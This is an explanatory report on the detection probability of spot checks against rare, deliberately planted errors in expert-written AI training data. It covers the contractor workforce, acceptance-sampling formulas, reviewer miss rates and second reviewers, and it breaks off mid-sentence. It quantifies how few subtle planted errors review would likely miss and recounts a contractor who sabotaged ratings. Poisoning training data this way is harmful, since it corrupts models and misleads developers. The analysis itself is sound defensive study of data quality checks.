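# Detection probability of spot checks for rare, deliberately hidden errors in expert data

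## How expert training data is produced and spot-checked

Expert data is training material for AI models that people with specialist knowledge are paid to write or grade. These people include doctors, lawyers, programmers, screenwriters and social workers, and many are part-time contractors. AI developers use the data to teach models professional skills that they learn poorly from internet text. Usually a second person reviews only some of the items in a set, and the developer accepts or rejects the whole set based on that review, which is called a spot check. Spot checks are a cheap way to find out whether a set is good on average. They also have to guard against a contractor who inserts errors on purpose and tries to hide them, and it is much less clear that they can. The detection probability of a spot check is the chance that reviewers notice at least one such error.

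### What the experts make

Most expert data consists of demonstrations, graded answers or scoring criteria. To make a demonstration, a contributor (anyone paid to write or grade training examples) writes a good answer to a request, and the model learns to imitate it.

A contributor makes a graded answer by judging a model's output. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox's (2026) investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes this work at OpenAI, where hundreds of contractors read real requests from ChatGPT users, summarise what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

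Scoring criteria, or rubrics, are checklists of what a good answer to a particular request must contain. Developers use them to score a model's attempts in bulk, often with a second model doing the scoring. An error in a rubric therefore affects more of the training than an error in other expert data, such as a single false demonstration, because it affects the score of every answer the developer marks against that rubric.

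### Who commissions it and who does it

Developers seldom recruit these specialists themselves. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier find them, assign them to projects and sell the results to developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The news site Bianet put Mercor's annualised revenue at roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

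Pay varies widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives a top rate of $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. Her *I Work in Hollywood* (2026) explains that an "expert" on these platforms usually has a higher degree and substantial experience in a field, and that a "generalist" ranks below that. Fowler earned $52 an hour as a generalist and $70 as an expert. Mercor gives its average as $105. At that rate, the $4 million a day comes to a little over an hour's pay per contractor per day. This estimate is rough because the two figures date from different months, but it fits a workforce in which many people each do a little work.

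Projects also divide the work into small parts. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who works after her day job on a team of 40 Mercor contractors. The team writes social-work tasks for an AI model, based on fictitious families. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further material. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project. Few contributors on a project like this see an item from beginning to end.

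### How review works

Some contractors only review other contractors' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives the fullest public account of their rules, drawing on internal documents from projects for OpenAI, which can include more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers may not use AI at all, including Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not run a contributor's text through an AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Instead, they look at the overall pattern of someone's work, including repeated words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. They don't tell the contributor why they are suspicious, because the contributor could then learn what to avoid. Mercor told Cox that it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they have used AI to complete a task.

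These signs concern whether a human did the work, not whether the work is correct. A specialist who types a false statement in their own words and at a normal pace shows none of them.

Quality review is harder to see from outside. Fowler spent some weeks on a video captioning project where unseen reviewers scored each contributor's work from 1 to 5. Most people were getting about 2, and managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored lower. Much of the feedback was about trivial changes, such as replacing "red" with "maroon". Managers recruited new reviewers from among the highest scorers, and a colleague who had done the job told Fowler that it paid nothing extra. This is one contractor's view of one project, and captioning is very different from medicine or law. But if specialist projects work in a similar way, their reviewers are contributors who recently scored well, have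 no particular training in finding mistakes, and mostly check whether work follows the guidelines.

They are probably in a hurry as well. A contractor on a project for a leading AI developer told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that pay for work over the limit was withheld. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the Guardian's reporting on people who rate Google's AI products, including one who had to complete dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who work to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Their median wage was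 $15 an hour, so most of them are not the specialists whom Mercor advertises for. The percentages may not apply to those specialists, but the time pressure evidently does.

Companies also monitor the work as it happens. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, which according to Mint is also used to catch people who use AI. Such software records what someone does at the keyboard but does not check whether a diagnosis in the finished example is right.

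All this reporting omits the most useful numbers, which are the share of items a second person reads and the share of errors in those items that the person notices.

### Why a specialist's error is hard to see

Suppose a musician is writing a demonstration response to this request: "Here is a melody in C major from a piano piece. Write it out for a clarinet in B flat, so that the two can play together." A clarinet in B flat sounds a whole tone lower than written, so the musician must write the melody a whole tone higher, in D major. Suppose the musician instead writes it a whole tone lower, in B flat major, and adds a clear and confident paragraph explaining why.

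A reviewer who does not read music well sees a complete answer. It names the new key, shifts every note by the same interval and explains the reasoning, so it would score full marks on a checklist of those points. Any clarinettist would spot the mistake in seconds, because the clarinet would sound in A flat while the piano played in C. The reviewer could also look up the rule in a minute or two, but nothing in a fluent answer prompts them to check.

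A smaller error is harder to catch. If the musician transposes the whole melody correctly and then changes one note in bar 37 by a semitone, knowing the transposition rule doesn't help much. Even a clarinettist would have to compare the two versions note by note, or play them, and a reviewer with ten minutes and a queue of other tasks may well do neither.

### Honest errors, careless work and planted errors

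An honest error is one that a contributor makes without intending to deceive, as when a musician transposes in the wrong direction. A planted error is one that a contributor puts in on purpose and tries to hide. The two can look identical, so a reviewer who finds a wrong note in bar 37 cannot tell from that item alone which kind it is.

Honest and planted errors differ in where they fall and how many there are. Contributors don't choose where they make honest errors, so these turn up in easy places as well as obscure ones, and a contributor who makes many will eventually make one that any reviewer would catch. Someone who plants errors can pick the items, keep each error small, surround it with excellent work and stop after three. Much of a review process's success against honest errors may come from catching the obvious ones.

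Careless work differs from both because the contributor doesn't intend errors but makes little effort to avoid them, for example by clicking through ratings at random or pasting in a chatbot's answer. Cox's sources say that AI use is common and that contributors are often removed for it. How much goes undetected is unclear. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a New Scientist report, quotes a trainer who tells the chatbot to avoid its usual habits of style and who thinks that only the most careless people get caught. Another trainer used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. A third began using it to check her work for departures from the guidelines, which breaks the rules but suggests care. None of the three wanted to damage a model, but the first two show that contributors can know a good deal about what reviewers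 look for, and that some already adjust their work to get past review.

A contractor who has trained models for various AI companies told Cox in September 2026 of sometimes choosing the worst answer on offer to sabotage the training. The contractor said that at other times they paid no attention and chose at random, so by this account one person produced both careless work and deliberate errors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", though the contractor doubted that these choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people also rate the results.

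If the contractor was telling the truth, at least one person with the access to sabotage training wanted to do so, and planted errors are not just hypothetical. We can't estimate from this account how common such people are. Cox had publicly asked reviewers to get in touch, and those with a grievance or a confession were probably more likely to answer. Other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same interview and added no evidence. It is also unknown whether any reviewer noticed the bad ratings, or whether any model got worse because of them.

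The method was also crude. A second person rating the same answers would immediately contradict someone who picked the worst one, and the contractor described no attempt to disguise the error. The musician who alters one note in bar 37 is much harder for reviewers to catch, and the interview contains no evidence either way about that kind of error.

### A batch of 10,000 examples

Little has been published about how expert data is reviewed in practice, so this example uses plausible numbers. Suppose a developer receives a batch of 10,000 expert-written examples, which it accepts or rejects as a whole, and reviewers read 500 of them, drawn at random. The obvious reason to read only 500 is cost. If one review takes half an hour at Mercor's average rate, reading the whole batch costs about $525,000, while reading 500 examples costs about $26,000. Statisticians call this method acceptance sampling,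 and factories have long used it to inspect goods.

A few items in the batch each contain one planted error. A reviewer who reads one of these items misses the error 70% of the time, which is close to what experimenters have found when they planted errors in manuscripts and sent them to journal referees.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of items in the batch | 10,000 |
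| n | number of items that reviewers read | 500 |
| f | coverage: the chance that reviewers read a given item | 5% |
| m | miss rate: the chance that a reviewer who reads an item with an error does not notice the error | 70% |
| D | number of planted errors in the batch | varies |
| q | catch chance: the chance that a reviewer both reads the item with a given planted error and notices the error | depends on f and m |

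The 5% and the 70% are assumptions, and a real project could differ widely from either. The contributor chooses D, so it has no fixed value.

The claim to test is that deliberate, subtle errors in expert data almost surely go undetected. In the example, any single error probably would, because reviewers read only 5% of the items and overlook most of the planted errors in them. But reviewers need to notice only one of the D errors to catch the contributor, so the chance of detection depends on how large D is and on whether the contributor can guess which items they will read.

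## The chance that a random sample contains a planted error

Suppose that reviewers draw their sample at random and that the contributor cannot find out which items they will draw. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers notice every planted error in the items they read. An error then escapes only if reviewers don't draw the item that contains it. Real reviewers miss some of the errors they read, so every detection probability in this section is an upper limit.

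### Counting the clean samples

Suppose a contributor submits ten items, two of which contain a planted error, and a reviewer draws three at random. There are 120 ways to choose three items from ten, all equally likely. The sample is clean only if all three come from the eight sound items, which can happen in 56 ways. The chance of a clean sample is therefore 56/120, or about 47%, and the chance that the sample contains at least one error is about 53%.

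The same count works for any batch. If D of the N items contain a planted error and reviewers draw n items, then

P(no planted error in the sample) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is one case of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of finding any particular number of defective items when inspectors draw a sample without putting items back. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, use it to plan checks on labelled datasets. They point out that the sampling does not depend on who made the errors or how likely they were to make them, because inspection comes afterwards. That matters a good deal for planted errors. All the chance in the formula comes from the reviewers' draw, so it holds even if the contributor chose every item with care.

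The formula is awkward to use directly, since C(10,000, 500) has more than 800 digits. It is easier to follow the errors one at a time. In the running example, the item with the first error is outside the sample with a chance of 9,500 in 10,000. If it is outside, the item with the second error is one of the 9,999 others, of which 9,499 are outside the sample. Multiplying D fractions of this kind gives exactly the same answer as the formula. When D is small compared with the batch, each fraction is very close to the first one, so

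P(no planted error in the sample) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

The coverage, n/N, is 5% in the example. With one planted error, the sample contains it 5% of the time. With ten, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the sample contains at least one error about 40% of the time. With 100, it contains at least one 99.4% of the time. For these numbers, the approximation and the exact formula agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

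Ten errors are only eight times as likely to lead to detection as one, because some samples contain two or more of them. The contributor's risk still rises quickly with the number of errors. Someone who plants a single error will almost certainly get away with it, but the chance of detection is about 50% at 14 errors and passes 95% at 59.

### Where acceptance sampling comes from

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) looked for the least inspection that would still protect a buyer from bad consignments. Both worked for the Bell telephone system, which bought and made parts in large quantities. They called a consignment a "lot", which means the same as "batch" here.

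In Dodge and Romig's method, the buyer first chooses a lot tolerance and a consumer's risk. The lot tolerance is the share of defective pieces above which a batch is unsatisfactory, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch whose defect rate is exactly at the tolerance. The inspector then checks a sample and accepts the batch if the number of defective pieces is no higher than a set limit, called the acceptance number. Many combinations of sample size and acceptance number meet both of the buyer's requirements. Dodge and Romig picked the one that needed the least inspection on average, counting the full inspection of any batch that failed. In their example, batches of 1,000 pieces usually contain 1% defectives, the tolerance is 5% and the consumer's risk is 10%. The inspector checks 130 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective.

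Dodge and Romig's appendix contains the exact formula above, extended to acceptance numbers greater than zero. It was too laborious to compute on a large scale in 1929, so they gave two approximations. For the chance that a sample contains no errors, these are (1 − D/N)^n and (1 − n/N)^D, and they noted that the second is better. With ten planted errors in the running example, the first gives a detection probability of 39.4% and the second gives 40.1%, which matches the exact figure to one decimal place. The first is less accurate because it allows for reviewers drawing the same item twice, which they never do.

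The US military began using acceptance sampling in the Second World War to test bullets, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute. Testing a bullet meant firing it, so testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The handbook stresses that the main purpose of the method is to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality.

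### Reading a sampling plan

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes a plan by its sample size and acceptance number, and judges it by its operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a batch against the share of defective items in it. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest defect rate the buyer will accept, then drop straight to zero. Only full inspection achieves that. The curve for a sampling plan slopes down gradually, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

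People usually describe the curve by two points. The acceptable quality limit, or AQL, is a low defect rate at which a batch should nearly always pass. The lot tolerance is a high defect rate at which it should rarely pass. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual standards as 95% acceptance at the AQL and 10% at the lot tolerance. The supplier then bears a 5% risk that a batch at the AQL fails, and the buyer a 10% risk that a batch at the lot tolerance passes.

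Suppose the developer in the running example accepts the batch only if the 500 reviewed items contain no errors. A batch with one defective item passes 95% of the time, so the AQL is one item in 10,000, or 0.01%. A batch with 45 defective items passes 10% of the time, so the lot tolerance is 0.45%. Between these two rates, the result depends largely on which items happen to be sampled. Klie and colleagues call this range the indifference zone and treat a batch that falls in it as good enough to accept. A batch with ten planted errors falls well inside that zone.

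### Plans that allow no errors in the sample

Plans with an acceptance number of zero are common, and they seem the obvious choice against planted errors. In 1996 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-1916, a standard in which every plan for counting defective items has an acceptance number of zero. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the reasoning was that organisations committed to continuous improvement would not want a plan that tolerates some defects. Edward Schilling, a statistician at General Electric, had published a plan of this kind for safety testing in 1978. It specifies what proportion of a batch to inspect to have 90% confidence that the defect rate is below a chosen limit.

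A rule that allows no errors in the sample can still let errors through in the rest of the batch. The first common misconception listed in Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* is that these plans let no errors through.

Li, Al-Refaie and Tsao, in *A Study on the Attributes Sampling Plans in MIL-STD-1916*, calculated how often a batch with exactly one defective item passes inspection under the military standard. The standard has seven ordinary levels of strictness. At the fifth, inspectors check 512 items from any batch of 9,217 to 17,408 items, which is very close to the running example. A batch with one defective item passes 94% to 97% of the time, depending on its size. At the seventh and strictest level, which the standard suggests for critical requirements, inspectors check 2,048 items, and the batch still passes 78% to 88% of the time.

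A military buyer using the fifth level on a batch of 10,000 items would have almost the same chance of finding a single planted error as the 500-item check in the running example, so that check is not unusually weak. The strictest level does much better against ten planted errors, because a sample of 2,048 items would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

### A defect rate is a different target from a fixed number of errors

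These plans work well for controlling a defect rate, which is what they were designed to do. If a badly adjusted machine spoils 1% of what it makes, a batch ten times as large will contain about ten times as many defects. A sample of a given size therefore has roughly the same chance of including a defect whether the batch is large or small.

Klie and colleagues tested this approach on two public datasets whose wrong labels other researchers had already counted. One contains 3,380 sentences with names to identify, and 6.4% of the sentences have errors. The other contains 24,799 film-review texts labelled as positive or negative, and 2.0% of the labels are wrong. The team designed plans that would nearly always accept an error rate of 1% and seldom accept one of 3%. The second dataset is more than seven times as large as the first but needed a sample only 17% larger (682 items against 585).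 In 1,000 simulated checks on each dataset, the plans rejected the first almost every time and gave mixed results on the second, as they should, since its error rate lies between the two limits.

Suppose someone plants ten more errors in the film-review dataset. A random sample of 682 items would include at least one of them about 24% of the time. It would also include about 14 of the existing honest errors. The ten planted errors would raise the overall error rate from 2.01% to 2.05%, and a plan that controls the rate is not designed to detect a change that small.

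A contributor who wants to plant ten errors doesn't need to plant more in a larger batch. If reviewers read 500 items and the batch grows from 10,000 to 100,000 items but still contains ten planted errors, coverage falls from 5% to 0.5% and the detection probability falls from 40% to about 5%.

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) compares two plans that each check 5% of a batch and reject it if any defect is found. One samples 25 items from a batch of 500, and the other samples 50 from a batch of 1,000. If 1% of the items are defective, the first plan rejects the batch 23% of the time and the second about 40% of the time. But at that rate the smaller batch contains five defective items and the larger one ten. If each batch instead contains five, both plans reject it about 23% of the time. The chance of detection therefore depends mainly on the number of items reviewed when the error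 rate is fixed, and on the share of the batch reviewed when the number of errors is fixed.

Dodge and Romig wrote in 1929 that an inspection meant to make sure every piece conforms has to cover every piece. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), they repeated the point and added that features vital to a product's function may not be suitable for sampling at all. They also assumed that each batch came from a single source under much the same conditions. The US Department of Defense's *MIL STD 105E*, for decades the best-known set of sampling tables, likewise assumes a series of batches from a stable process. A contributor who writes 9,990 sound examples and ten false ones does not meet that assumption.

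Incentives also differ between accidental and deliberate errors. Dodge and Romig found that their tables improved quality mainly because failed batches cost the manufacturer money, which gave the factory a strong reason to find and fix the fault. The international standard for these plans, as iSixSigma quotes it, is likewise meant to put economic and psychological pressure on suppliers to keep their average quality up. This pressure works on a supplier who would rather not produce defects, but someone who produces them on purpose responds by producing fewer and hiding them better.

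Some sampling methods that save inspectors work also make planted errors harder to catch. In double sampling, inspectors check a small first sample and take a second only if the first result is unclear. In sequential sampling, they decide after each item whether to stop. Klie and colleagues found that stopping early could cut the number of items to inspect by up to half compared with estimating the error rate directly. But the savings depend on stopping when a batch looks clearly good, and a batch with ten planted errors and few others would look that way, so reviewers would stop early and check fewer of its items.

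### How many items reviewers would have to read

The approximation for a clean sample also shows how large a sample needs to be. Let β be the chance of missing every planted error that the developer is willing to tolerate. Setting (1 − n/N)^D equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. With ten planted errors in 10,000 items, β^(1/10) is about 0.741, so reviewers need to read about 25.9% of the batch, or 2,590 items. If 1% of the batch is defective, there are 100 errors, and reading about 295 items is enough. In a very large batch with the same 1% rate, the required sample rises only to 299, which is the source of the common advice to check about 300 items. That advice is sound for a 1% defect rate, but a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of ten errors in 10,000 items.

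The 1941 tables provide a check on the formula. For a batch of 1,000 with a tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and an acceptance number of zero, the tables give a sample size of 75. The formula gives 74 with D = 30 and β = 0.1, and the tables round samples of this size to the nearest five.

The table below applies the formula to the running example. The costs again assume half an hour per review at Mercor's average rate.

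| Planted errors in 10,000 items | Detection probability if reviewers read 500 | Items to read for 95% detection | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 | $499,000 |
| 3 | 14% | 6,320 | $332,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 2,590 | $136,000 |
| 30 | 79% | 950 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 295 | $15,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single planted error, reviewers must read 95% of the batch. That share falls as the number of errors rises, and with 30 errors, reviewers can read less than a tenth of the items and have the same chance of finding at least one. The 500 reviews, which cost the developer $26,000, therefore give very good protection against a contributor who plants 100 errors but rather little against one who plants three.

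The required sample size also depends on how much risk the developer will tolerate. Reviewing about 670 items gives an even chance of finding at least one of ten errors. That may be enough to deter a contributor who has a lot to lose, and the chance of detection grows over several batches. If a contributor plants ten errors in each of five batches and reviewers read 500 items from each, the contributor has only about an 8% chance of getting through all five undetected.

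People who check for deliberate tampering in other fields have arrived at the same calculation. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, worked out a simple bound on the sample size for election audits that check whether at least a given number of precincts have false results. Inspectors of nuclear material use the formula above to decide how many containers to open. Both groups calculate the sample size from the number of bad objects that would do harm. A developer could do the same if it knew how many planted errors it takes to change a model.

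### What a clean sample rules out

A developer who has checked a random sample and found no errors often wants to know how high the batch's defect rate could still be. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the plausible upper limit at 3/n for a sample of n items, or 0.6% for a sample of 500.

The 3 comes from the usual 95% standard. If the true defect rate is p, the chance that n items are all clean is about (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × p, the average number of errors in a sample of that size, is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

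If a sample of 500 contains no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 60 items in a batch of 10,000. The exact calculation gives 58, because the sample is 5% of the batch. So even after a perfect reviewer reads 500 examples and finds no errors, the developer cannot rule out several dozen planted errors at 95% confidence. Getting the limit below ten would take a clean sample of about 2,590 items.

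The rule gives the largest number of errors that would still fit the result reasonably well. It does not mean that the batch probably contains 60 errors, or even one. The chance that it contains any depends on what the developer believed about the contributor beforehand. Suppose the developer thought there was a 10% chance that the contributor had planted ten errors and a 90% chance that there were none. A clean sample is certain if there are no errors and about 60% likely if there are ten, so after seeing a clean sample, the developer should lower the 10% to about 6%. If the developer had instead suspected 100 planted errors, the same sample would lower the 10% to less than 0.1%.

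## What changes when reviewers miss errors in front of them

The previous section assumed that reviewers notice every planted error they read. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for checking plant shipments, tells inspectors not to assume that they will spot the pest on every infested plant they examine. Pests can be hard to see, infected plants may show no symptoms, and inspectors make mistakes. In factory inspection, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a Virginia Polytechnic Institute dissertation, had already pointed out that acceptance sampling traditionally assumed perfect inspection, despite considerable evidence that most inspectors make errors.

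In the running example, the miss rate m is 70%, so a reviewer who reads an item with a planted error notices the error 30% of the time.

### The chance of catching one error

To catch a particular planted error, reviewers have to draw the item that contains it and then notice the error. They draw the item with chance f, and once they have it in front of them they notice the error with chance 1 − m. The catch chance is therefore

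q = f(1 − m)

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. A single planted error escapes 98.5% of the time. If reviewers catch or miss each error independently of the others, all D errors escape with chance (1 − q)^D, so

P(reviewers notice at least one planted error) ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^D

Vets who test herds for disease use the same formula. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives it with diseased animals in place of planted errors and the test's sensitivity in place of 1 − m.

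If reviewers miss 70% of the errors they see, the detection probability is 1.5% with one planted error in the batch, 14% with ten, and 98% with 250. A perfect reviewer would have an even chance of detecting a contributor who planted 14 errors, while a reviewer with a 70% miss rate would have the same chance only if the contributor planted 46. For a 95% chance, the number of planted errors rises from 59 to 199. In general, a miss rate of m lets a contributor plant about 1/(1 − m) times as many errors at the same risk of detection, which is a little over three times as many here.

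### The exact formula

The exact calculation considers each possible number of planted errors in the sample. If the sample contains k of them, reviewers miss them all with chance m^k. Weighting this by the hypergeometric chance of drawing exactly k gives

P(reviewers notice none) = Σ [C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)] × m^k

where the sum runs over every possible k. The small example from the previous section had ten items, two of them with planted errors, and a reviewer who read three. Of the 120 possible samples, 56 contain no errors, 56 contain one and eight contain both. With a 70% miss rate, the chance that the reviewer notices nothing is (56 + 56 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.49)/120, or about 83%. The detection probability is therefore 17%, compared with 53% for a perfect reviewer. The approximate formula also gives 17%.

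Kotz and Johnson (1981), in *Incomplete and False Identification Distributions*, describe this combination of two distributions, which grew out of work on auditing and quality control. They show that the average number of errors found is n(1 − m)D/N, which equals qD. If the batch in the running example contains ten planted errors, reviewers find 0.15 of them on average.

The exact formula reached veterinary science later, in Cameron and Baldock's *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (1998). They observed that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula allowed for imperfect tests and finite herds but was inconvenient to compute. Modern computers have removed that obstacle. The program in Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* usually finds the required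 sample size within seconds. In the running example, the approximation is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer for any number of planted errors, so the rest of this section uses the approximation.

### Why reading everything is not enough

With perfect reviewers, a developer can always reach a 95% detection probability by reading enough items, but this is not always possible when reviewers miss errors. If they read every item once, f is 1 and the detection probability is 1 − m^D, the highest that any sample size can give. For a single planted error, that is 30%.

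*Attribute Sampling Plans* calls full inspection the only way to be sure of every item, but even that gives certainty only if the inspectors miss nothing. Green's program allows for missed errors, and it stops with an error message if the test is too weak to reach the target even when the whole population is tested.

To find the sample size for a chosen risk β of missing every planted error, divide the earlier formula by 1 − m:

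n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)) / (1 − m)

If the answer is larger than N, no sample is big enough.

| Planted errors in 10,000 items | Detection if perfect reviewers read 500 | Detection if reviewers read 500 and miss 70% | Detection if reviewers read everything once and miss 70% | Items to read for 95% detection with a 70% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% | 30% | impossible |
| 3 | 14% | 4% | 66% | impossible |
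| 10 | 40% | 14% | 97% | 8,630 |
| 30 | 79% | 36% | over 99.9% | 3,170 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 78% | over 99.9% | 980 |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | 400 |

One full reading gives a 95% chance of detection only if the batch contains at least nine planted errors. With ten errors, reviewers have to read 86% of the batch, which costs about $453,000 under the earlier assumptions. Perfect reviewers would have to read only 26%. A more sensitive test needs a much smaller sample. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agency that inspects animal and plant health, calculates that a test with 86% sensitivity can find at least one of ten infected animals by sampling about 30% of the herd.

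A common shortcut hides this ceiling on detection. For small lots, the International Plant Protection Convention multiplies the number of infested units by the chance of noticing an infestation, rounds down, and treats the result as a number of perfectly visible units. With ten planted errors and a 70% miss rate, a developer using this method would plan for three errors that reviewers never miss and calculate a required sample of about 6,320 items. But reviewers who read that many items and miss 70% of errors have only an 88% chance of detecting at least one of the ten, because they may miss every error they read. The shortcut also implies that a full reading always succeeds, although it fails 3% of the time. At 5% coverage, the shortcut's detection probability is within a percentage point of the correct one, so the mistake matters mainly to developers planning a thorough review.

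### What a clean sample rules out now

Misses also weaken the conclusions a developer can draw when reviewers find nothing. Green gives a version of the rule of three for imperfect tests. In the notation used here, it raises the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample from 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − m))

For a sample of 500 and a miss rate of 70%, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/150, or 2%. The developer therefore cannot rule out up to about 200 planted errors in the batch of 10,000, compared with about 60 if the reviewers were perfect. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 items and find no errors, there could still be up to eight planted errors at the same confidence level, because reviewers would miss all eight about 6% of the time.

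In the previous section, a developer who began with a 10% suspicion that the contributor had planted ten errors could lower it to 6% after a clean sample. If reviewers miss 70% of the errors in the sample, the developer can lower it only to 8.7%. With the same miss rate, a 10% suspicion of 100 planted errors falls to 2.4%, compared with less than 0.1% if reviewers missed nothing.

Reviewers who miss some errors will underestimate how many there are. If they never flag a sound item, the true error rate is roughly the observed rate divided by 1 − m, where m is the share of errors they miss in the items they check. Suppose m is 0.7 and they find six errors in 500 items from a batch of 10,000. The observed rate is 1.2%, so the best estimate for the batch is 4%, or 400 items. This correction works for estimating overall quality, but it needs a good estimate of m and doesn't identify the items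 with missed errors.

### False alarms

Reviewers also flag correct items by mistake. This happens easily when the standard is partly a matter of taste, as when Fowler's reviewers on the captioning project replaced "red" with "maroon".

False alarms can affect whether a batch is accepted much more than misses do. Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, calculated the effect of both on a batch of 100 items, ten of them defective, which inspectors accept immediately if they flag at most one item in a sample of 20. Perfect inspectors accept this batch 36% of the time. Inspectors who miss a quarter of the defects accept it 54% of the time, but inspectors who miss nothing and wrongly flag 10% of the good items accept it only 7% of the time. False alarms have the larger effect because the sample contains about 18 good items and two bad ones, which leaves many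 more opportunities for a false alarm than for a miss.

The imbalance between false flags and genuine catches is far greater when errors are rare. If reviewers read 500 items from a batch with ten planted errors, an average of about 499.5 are sound. A false-alarm rate of 1% then produces about five false flags, against an average of 0.15 genuine catches. If the developer rejected every batch with a flag in the sample, a batch with no errors would pass less than 1% of the time. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, also found that inspection errors of 1% drastically reduce the chance of acceptance under plans that allow no defects.

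This doesn't count in favour of spot checks, because a rule that rejects nearly everything stops most honest work along with most planted errors, and the developer learns nothing about who planted what. In practice someone has to check each flag before acting on it. For disease outbreaks, APHIS similarly recommends confirmation by a second laboratory or further sampling, and warns that a protocol that almost eliminates false positives will also miss more real cases.

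When a case must pass several steps to count as detected, Sergeant multiplies the sensitivities of the steps. Suppose a second expert checks every flag in the running example and agrees with 80% of the genuine ones. The chance that a planted error in a reviewed item is both flagged and confirmed is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. With ten planted errors, the detection probability falls from 14% to 11%.

### A second reviewer

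The most direct way to reduce misses is to have two people read each item and follow up if either flags it. If they miss errors independently, both miss a given error with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so full review has a 51% chance of finding a single planted error, up from 30% with one reader. With r independent reviewers, each with miss rate m, the combined miss rate is m^r, and getting it below 5% takes nine reviewers. Nine complete readings of the batch would cost about $4.7 million.

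*Impact of inspection errors on performance measures of a complete repeat inspection* examines plans that choose the number of inspections by minimising the total cost of inspecting, accepting bad items and rejecting good ones. A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between reading more items and rereading the same ones. In the running example, 500 reviews can cover 500 items once, which gives a catch chance of 1.5%, or 250 items twice, which gives 0.025 × 0.51, or about 1.3%. Until reviewers have read every item once, an extra review raises the catch chance more on an unread item, because a second reader can add something only when the first has missed an error. This assumes that the planted errors are equally likely to be in any item.

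The developer also has to decide how to combine the reviewers' verdicts. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) derives acceptance probabilities for inspectors who examine the same sample without seeing each other's verdicts. In its worked example, five fictitious inspectors check three garments from a batch of 15. When they decide each garment by majority vote and their error rates are moderate, the plan behaves much as it would with perfect inspectors. When a single objection is enough to fail a garment, false alarms accumulate and the plan rejects far too many good batches.

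Majority voting works badly for errors that most reviewers miss. If five independent reviewers each miss an error 70% of the time, at least three of them notice it only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for one reviewer working alone. At least one of the five notices it 83% of the time. A majority vote improves detection only when each reviewer is more likely than not to see the error. To catch subtle planted errors, a developer would have to follow up every objection, including the false alarms.

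### Reviewers with the same blind spot

These gains depend on the second reviewer noticing errors that the first one missed. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the second reading catches nothing new and the miss rate stays at 70%.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all planted errors are ones that any reviewer misses 40% of the time, and the other half are ones that nobody ever notices. The average miss rate is still 70%. Two reviewers both miss an error of the first sort 16% of the time and an error of the second sort every time, which gives an average of 58%. More generally, if m varies from error to error and reviewers are otherwise independent, then

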